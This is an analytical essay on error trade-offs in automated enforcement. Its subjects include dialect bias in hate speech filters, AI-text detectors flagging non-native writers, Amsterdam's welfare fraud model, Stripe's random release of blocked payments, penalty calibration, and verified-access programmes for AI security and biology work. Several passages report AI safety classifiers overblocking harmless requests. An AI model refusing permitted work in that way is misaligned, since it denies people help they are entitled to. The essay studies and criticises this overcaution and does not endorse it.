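In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid annotators. They compared errors on African American English and on the English more typical of white users, using a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In one collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white users. In the other collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of non-abusive tweets, respectively, as abusive.

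The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94% against 88%. That accuracy is consistent with its false positive rate only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the African American English tweets offensive, leaving few inoffensive ones to get wrong. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that its system served Black users better.

The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told new annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. If the original annotators had mislabelled harmless tweets as offensive, the classifier was scored as correct when it flagged them too, so the true false positive rate may be higher than 46.3%.

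In newer tests, the direction of the error depends on the system. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless prompts in standard English, and it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English than in standard English. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to the dialect and not just to unusual spelling. But the language model's rewrites may exaggerate each dialect's features.

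There is much less evidence about actual bans. FACT repeats a 2019 finding by Facebook researchers that Instagram users who seemed to be Black were 50% more likely than white users to have their accounts automatically disabled. But NBC News, which revealed the research in 2020, reported that the figure described a proposed set of rules. The figure also includes both correct and mistaken bans, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from false positives without re-reviewing the banned accounts.

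### False accusations of writing with AI

Schools and publishers use detectors that estimate whether software wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 English-test essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the Chinese students' essays and 5% of the Americans'. All seven flagged the same 18 essays by Chinese students.

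The researchers attributed this to *perplexity*, a measure of how hard each next word is for a language model to predict. AI-written text and writing with a limited vocabulary both tend to have low perplexity. When ChatGPT replaced the American pupils' words with simpler ones, the average flag rate rose to 57%. However, the samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and topic as well as native language. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review focused on medical students, found a similar gap across six experiments, with median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones.

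Later studies make the problem look less uniform. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts that predated ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a native speaker raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so paying for editing may raise or lower a writer's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. The study included no native writers, so it cannot measure a gap between the groups.

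The kind of text can matter more than who wrote it. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums, a small but statistically significant difference. Park and colleagues tested a detector from the same OpenAI research on academic manuscripts, and it flagged 93% of them.

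The effect of being a non-native writer also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. The non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than those of native pupils, probably because Czech grammar is complicated and mistakes make words harder to predict.

Some commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran the detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or people who had taken English tests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted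 Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that another detector, Pangram, flagged one of 5,000 abstracts it should have passed. But it also missed between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, so it avoids false positives partly by letting a lot of AI-written text through.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still lead to wrongful penalties. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged 38% to 80% of the improved versions, depending on the detector and the period. If a university allows students to polish their English with AI, penalizing them for such flags would be wrong, even though the flags correctly detect AI. Students writing in a second language have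 the most reason to use this help.

### Why two kinds of equality conflict

Making groups equal on one error measure can make them unequal on another, which complicates the obvious remedy of requiring equal treatment. Suppose a welfare office checks applications from two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, and mistakes are twice as common in group B. In both groups, the office's model catches 80% of applications with mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

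| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with mistakes | 100 | 200 |
| Mistakes caught | 80 | 160 |
| Sound applications flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 47% | 67% |

An honest applicant runs the same risk in either group, but a flag means something different. More than half of the flagged people in group A have done nothing wrong, compared with a third in group B. The reason is clear from the precision formula, rewritten as odds:

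$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

If a model has the same detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* for two groups with different base rates *b*, its precision must differ between them, unless it never flags a sound application.

The office could raise precision for group A to 67% if it still caught 80 mistakes but flagged only 40 sound applications. An honest person in group B would then be more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. To equalise precision at 47% while keeping the false positive rate at 10% in both groups, the office would have to catch only 71 of group B's 200 mistakes. It would then miss 64% of the mistakes in group B and 20% of those in group A.

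### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam faced this conflict when it built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists access to its code and ran their tests on its data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes this work. The model scored applications on 15 features, excluding nationality and gender. The city investigated flagged applications, and could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

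| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the data deserved investigation. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of that difference may reflect caseworkers' suspicions.

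Amsterdam chose to equalise the last measure in the table to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, but this does not protect honest applicants equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rate would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications were sound.

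The city weighted past cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality, then retrained the model. On earlier applications, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in how often they were wrongly flagged. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the model also became less fair to full-time parents.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Three months of applications may be too few to tell a lasting reversal from chance. The model also led to more investigations, which found problems hardly more often than before. Its threshold was probably too low for real applicants, because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally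 flagged about 7% of people.

Amsterdam shelved the project that November. The city's caseworkers were also biased: they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Abandoning the model therefore left the city with different errors, which it had measured only because it tried to build the model.

### The people harmed by missed abuse and fraud

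Too little enforcement also harms people. People reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never report. One person can suffer from both errors. Rodney lost her accounts first to hackers whom Meta had failed to stop, and then to Meta's own enforcement. Bank of America froze the benefit cards of some people who had just reported a theft.

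Missed abuse can also silence people. FACT cites a 2025 survey of more than 7,000 users in 86 countries, which three campaign groups ran after Meta relaxed its rules. Among people of colour, 78% said they saw more harmful content and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. The survey has the same weakness as those about wrongful bans, since people who have suffered abuse are more likely to answer. But it covers a harm that a count of wrongful removals would leave out.

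Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table compares a list of offensive words with PolyGuard, a modern AI safety model.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
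|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 61% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 83% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 4% | 100% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% | 100% | 57% | 40% |

The word list recognises so few Arabic and Hindi words that it offers speakers of those languages no protection against this kind of hate. It appears to treat them best only when false positives are the sole measure. PolyGuard wrongly flags more in Arabic than in English and also misses more hate. Larger models separated hateful from harmless sentences much better than a small model did in nine of the languages, but they barely improved on it in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

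The sentences were deliberately difficult, and PolyGuard's developers built it to screen requests to AI models, not social media posts, so these are not any platform's error rates. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. The researchers do warn against reading too much into rankings. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 sentences in each would still show a gap of about nine percentage points between the best and the worst by chance.

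Failing to remove hate speech can do far more harm than wrongly deleting a post. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's systems had failed to respond properly to posts targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified them. Raising the threshold for removing posts in a minority's language would spare some of its speakers wrongful removals but expose others to more abuse. Such a community suffers from both errors, much as a body suffers from both infection and its own immune response. Its members therefore have a better reason than the platform to weigh the two fairly, although someone who loses an account and someone who receives threats may disagree about where to set the threshold.

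## How thresholds and penalties can be calibrated

To set a threshold well, an operator needs to know how many of the cases just above it are harmless, but blocking a case often prevents the operator from finding out. If a payment company refuses a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because only the cases that the system allows get a label of harmful or harmless. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether applicants would repay only by lending to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in criminal courts. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime.

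Selective labels also damage the next version of a detector. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2018, gives an example from Stripe, an online payments company. The company trains a fraud model on nine months of payments and starts blocking payments that score above 50 out of 100. A year later it trains a new model the same way, and the new model performs much worse. The old model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doubts that this explains such a large drop.

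### Releasing a random share of blocks

Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then wait about 60 days for cardholders to dispute them. Suppose a company's model wants to block 10,000 payments, and the company releases a random 5% of them, or 500. Each released payment represents 20, because it had a one in 20 chance of release. If 300 turn out to be harmless, the company can estimate that 300 × 20 = 6,000 of the 10,000 blocks are wrongful, a precision of 40%. The margin of error for a random sample of 500 is about 4.3 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 5,600 and 6,400.

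A company can also use the released payments to estimate its model's detection rate. In another of Manapat's examples, a company handles a million payments. The 900,000 that score below 50 go through, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. The company releases 5,000 of the 100,000 that score above 50 and finds 4,000 frauds, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the full 100,000. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

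Releasing every blocked payment with the same probability wastes money on near-certain fraud. Stripe preferred to release more payments with scores just above the threshold, where the model was least sure, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that scored 100. If payment *i* has a probability $\pi_i$ of release, the estimated number of wrongful blocks is

$$\widehat{W}=\sum_{i\ \text{released and harmless}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

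A payment with a 20% chance of release counts as five payments, and one with a one in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. A single payment with that much weight can distort the whole estimate. Stripe's estimates fluctuated at first because heavily weighted payments entered and left the 90-day measurement period. With enough data, though, Stripe can work out how any other threshold would have performed without trying it on customers.

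The method assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block all attempts in a checkout session together. This also helps security, because if each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through.

The company has to let some fraud through to gather this evidence. In the first example it allows 200 fraudulent payments, which would cost $20,000 at $100 each. Manapat imagines a risk team that sets a budget of $10,000 a month for this purpose. The merchant normally bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a payment company that runs such an experiment ought to refund the merchant. The experiment also immediately lets 300 honest customers buy what they wanted.

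### When releasing a case would be indefensible

Random release is indefensible when a single miss could do grave and permanent harm. Letting through 5% of blocked child abuse images would harm the children in them again. Answering 5% of blocked requests for help with nerve gas might arm somebody. The company would also get very little evidence, because it would probably never learn which users had done harm. Even in a dangerous field, however, a wide safety margin blocks some questions that are safe to answer. Anthropic could have answered a random share of the plainly harmless biology questions that its first Fable 5 classifier blocked.

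Operators can also estimate their errors with a shadow deployment, like Anthropic's trial of its two-stage classifier. The UK tax authority could have done this with its travel records for a few months and compared the results with payroll data before it stopped anyone's child benefit. It would have shown whom the new rule would affect, but someone would still have had to judge whether the flagged cases were harmful. A shadow deployment is also safe only if another defence is working in the meantime.

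An operator can also plant cases that it knows to be harmless and count how many the system flags. If the system flags none of 1,000, the operator can be 95% confident that the false positive rate for cases of that kind is below 0.3%. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of cases, and testers may not think to plant them all. For example, a tester who plants school chemistry questions may not think to include pictures of chessboards.

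Expert judgement can replace some of the missing outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. Weighting cannot help with a type of case that decision-makers always block, because there are no released cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. But experts who share a prejudice will also agree, and a model trained on their decisions would learn that prejudice.

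The same difficulty arises in medicine. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect the patient never to recover, nobody can know whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates models separately on patients whose outcomes are known and on those whose outcomes experts had to guess. An enforcer could report its error rates in the same way, so that readers would know how much those rates depend on expert opinion.

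Disagreement between decision-makers can also help with calibration. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, the behavior of people released by lenient judges shows how some of the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. A platform could compare lenient and strict moderators in the same way, but it would learn nothing about cases that every moderator blocks.

### Matching the penalty to the certainty

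The cost rule earlier compared one penalty with doing nothing. With several penalties available, the operator also needs to know when to move from a milder one to a harsher one. Let *H* be the harm that a guilty user would do if left alone. Suppose penalty 1 costs an innocent person $c_1$ and prevents a share $e_1$ of the harm, while the harsher penalty 2 costs $c_2$ and prevents $e_2$. The extra severity is worthwhile when the probability of guilt *p* satisfies

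$$p>\frac{c_2-c_1}{(c_2-c_1)+(e_2-e_1)H}$$

The table applies this to a platform where a guilty user would do 1,000 units of harm. A temporary hold prevents only 80% of that harm because some offenders wait and start again.

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Share of harm prevented | Best response when the probability of guilt is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | Below 0.5% |
| Warning | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
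| Temporary hold | 10 | 80% | 1.5% to 83% |
| Permanent closure | 1,000 | 100% | Above 83% |

If closure were the only available penalty, the platform should close accounts at a suspicion of 50%. Once it can also impose a hold, it should intervene at a much lower level of suspicion but close accounts only above 83%, because closing an innocent user's account instead of holding it causes another 990 units of harm, while closing a guilty user's account prevents only another 200.

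Adding a review further weakens the case for automatic closure. Suppose a hold stops all harm while it lasts, and a reviewer who is always right can check the account before the hold ends. If the review counts as a loss of five units, it is worthwhile when the chance that the user is innocent is above about 0.5%. Software that estimates a 99% chance of guilt should therefore still wait for a person before doing something irreversible. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the advantage of review, but the reduction would have to be large to change this conclusion.

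An operator can apply the same idea in many ways. Stripe lets merchants send payments of intermediate risk to staff instead of blocking them, and an AI developer can use a fallback. A platform that suspects a hijacked account could stop it from sending money or messages to strangers while letting its owner download photographs.

This approach depends on knowing the probability of guilt, and a score of 90 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance. The operator can estimate the probability by releasing some payments at random. If 30% of the released payments that scored around 55 were fraudulent, the operator should treat a score of 55 as a 30% chance of fraud.

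Milder penalties can also do more damage in total, because they make it easier to act on weak evidence. A hold that does a hundredth as much harm as a ban but affects 100 times as many innocent people does just as much harm overall. Harm also accumulates the longer a hold lasts. If each day does an innocent user 1% as much harm as a permanent closure, then after 100 days the hold has done as much harm as the closure would. An operator that relies on holds therefore needs a deadline after which access returns automatically unless a reviewer has found a good reason to extend the hold.

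### Guaranteeing a limit on errors

An operator that follows the Neyman–Pearson approach and limits one error rate has to choose its threshold from a finite sample. Suppose a platform wants to flag at most 0.1% of harmless posts. It scores 10,000 posts that are known to be harmless and were not used to train the detector. The obvious threshold leaves exactly ten of them, or 0.1%, above it. With this threshold, there is a 58% chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 0.1%, because the sample may have contained unusually few harmless posts with high scores.

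The platform can control that risk by choosing a higher threshold. If a threshold leaves *m* of *n* harmless examples above it, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

For 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, this probability is 6.7% if five are above the threshold and 2.9% if four are. A platform that wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit should therefore allow at most four above the threshold. The formula works for any detector, however bad, because it relies only on the ranking of the scores, but a bad detector will catch very little abuse at that threshold.

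To guarantee with 95% confidence that it meets a limit of 0.1%, a platform needs at least 2,995 harmless examples, even if it allows none of them above the threshold. Separate guarantees for 24 languages would take about 72,000 examples. Without separate guarantees, a platform could meet the overall limit while wrongly flagging a large share of the posts in a language that few of its users write in.

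*Conformal* methods offer a weaker guarantee, which lets the platform set its threshold less cautiously. They keep the false positive rate within the limit on average, over all the samples the platform might have drawn. Nine of the 10,000 examples could then score above the threshold, but the platform would have a 46% chance of exceeding its limit with the particular sample it drew. A regulator that accepts a "guaranteed" error rate should ask which of the two guarantees the company is making.

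Both kinds of guarantee depend on future cases resembling past ones. This is much more plausible for harmless users, who have no reason to imitate criminals, than for attackers. A company that guarantees to miss at most 1% of attacks may break its promise as soon as someone invents a new method. Harmless users can change too, for example when a new game or a pandemic affects what they post.

Selective labels can invalidate the guarantee even if nothing changes. In Manapat's example of a million payments, about 20,000 of the 910,000 legitimate ones scored above 50, a false positive rate of 2.2%. If the company took its harmless examples only from payments it had allowed, none would score above 50, and it would conclude that its false positive rate was zero. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a harder version, in which the model determines which outcomes anyone sees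 and also changes people's behaviour.

### Verified access for professionals

The Decoder points out that a security researcher may have to reproduce a known vulnerability before patching it. An attacker could make an identical request. Verification gives the system evidence about the person making the request, in addition to its wording.

Suppose 5% of the people who ask a model for an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a security hole, are criminals. If a verification process approves 95% of the honest applicants and 2% of the criminals, only about 0.1% of approved users will be criminals. If helping a criminal is 99 times as bad as refusing an honest user, then under the cost rule the developer should refuse when the chance that the user is a criminal is above 1%. It should therefore refuse these requests from unverified users and help verified ones. A stolen account or a dishonest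 employee would undermine the verification, so both of the main cybersecurity programmes require strong login security.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, now has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities |
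| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled vulnerability research |

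All three of Anthropic's tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted to the tier. OpenAI varies access by model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red, so most independent researchers still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

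Verification reduces the number of false positives but does not eliminate them. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and warns that its safeguards may also stop permitted work. OpenAI may block, slow or reroute approved users' requests that look too ambiguous.

Biologists have similar programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards, which addresses the gap left by the public version of Fable. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners. Intent is harder to verify in biology than in computer security. A security tester can show written permission from a system's owner, but nobody can give permission on behalf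 of everyone a dangerous virus might infect.

#### Privacy and delay

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company also keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse, unless they are organisations with an existing exemption. A security team's requests may contain stolen passwords or details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which makes the stored data valuable to attackers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

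Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days, so a team that applies only after discovering an attack like the one on Hugging Face may get its answer too late. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

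#### Exclusion and the gatekeeper's power

The evidence that helps identify genuine professionals also favours established ones. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with security certificates, and have a recent test report, contract or client reference. A skilled newcomer may have none of these. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

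Some exclusions concern the applicant's surroundings. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they count against honest people because of where they live or whom they work for. The US government helps review every application for the highest tier, so a foreign power company may need its approval to test the company's defences with the most permissive version of the model.

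Applicants have little protection against mistakes. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation on one of its two higher tiers exceeds its limit on users in the developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This is a harsh penalty for one extra account. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed access from some individuals after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised for "our error" but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

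The developers are also deciding who may compete in the security business. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm sells using this access. OpenAI forbids customers from extending Daybreak to their own clients and directs them to a partner programme. It also sells security tools itself. A developer can defend such limits because it cannot easily check who the final user is. But a rejected firm has reason to suspect a commercial motive, and only an appeal to an outside reviewer who can see the developer's reasons could resolve that suspicion.

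Even so, an honest professional is better off with a flawed programme than with a block on everyone. The comparison is less clear if a developer makes its public safeguards stricter because it assumes anyone with a good reason can apply. Students and people who never qualify would then lose help they used to get.

### Making enforcers pay

Compensation can correct an enforcer's incentive to be too strict, but only if most of the people harmed receive it. In the earlier example, an enforcer that bore only 1% of the harm from wrongful actions chose a threshold of about 1% instead of 50%. Full compensation for every victim would raise the threshold back to about 50%, but if only 3% of victims obtained compensation, the threshold would rise to 3.8%.

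Actual claim rates can be lower than that. After the UK tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit payments, it compensated only about one person for every 280 families affected. Automatically paying each family £5 a day, without requiring proof of loss, would have cost about £2.2 million if every family had waited 30 days. That is small compared with the £60 million the scheme protected, but it might have persuaded officials to keep the payroll check they dropped. The incentive is weaker for a public agency than for a company, because taxpayers bear the cost unless it comes out of the responsible department's budget.

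Existing law often requires more than a mistake before it imposes liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that act in good faith when they remove material they consider objectionable. Copyright law allows damages against someone who knowingly misrepresents that a post infringes copyright. Stephanie Lenz sued under that rule after Universal Music had YouTube take down a home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is lawful before demanding its removal, but is not liable if it sincerely and wrongly believes the use is unlawful. Software errors rarely involve a knowing lie, so a rule like this gives companies little reason to reduce them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties,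 but an honest mistake is not necessarily a breach.

The most direct evidence that payments improve decisions comes from a laboratory game by Fiala and Husovec, but its players were not running a service with millions of users. The Dutch benefits affair is evidence that financial incentives influence real agencies, though in that case they encouraged the wrong thing, recovering more money. A law on wrongful actions would also have to cover serious failures to act on abuse, or it would reward enforcers for ignoring it.

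### Making enforcers publish their error rates

Publishing accuracy figures is cheaper than liability and lets users, journalists and regulators compare companies, but the evidence that it changes enforcers' behaviour is weak. Meta began publishing the precision of its enforcement in 2025 and later reported fewer mistakes on Instagram, but it had decided to reduce mistakes before it published the figures. The EU's reporting rules have produced many figures, several of which contradict each other.

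A better test comes from medicine, where New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals in the early 1990s. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that the reports led providers to choose healthier patients for surgery, and that sicker patients did worse as a result.

A platform could improve its published precision in the same way, by acting only on obvious violations and leaving up threats that take judgement to identify. Publishing the miss rate as well would expose this. Both figures should come from random samples that an outside auditor selects. The auditor would also need to report results separately for each language and type of violation. Otherwise, a platform could improve its averages by abandoning enforcement in a small language that its software handles badly.
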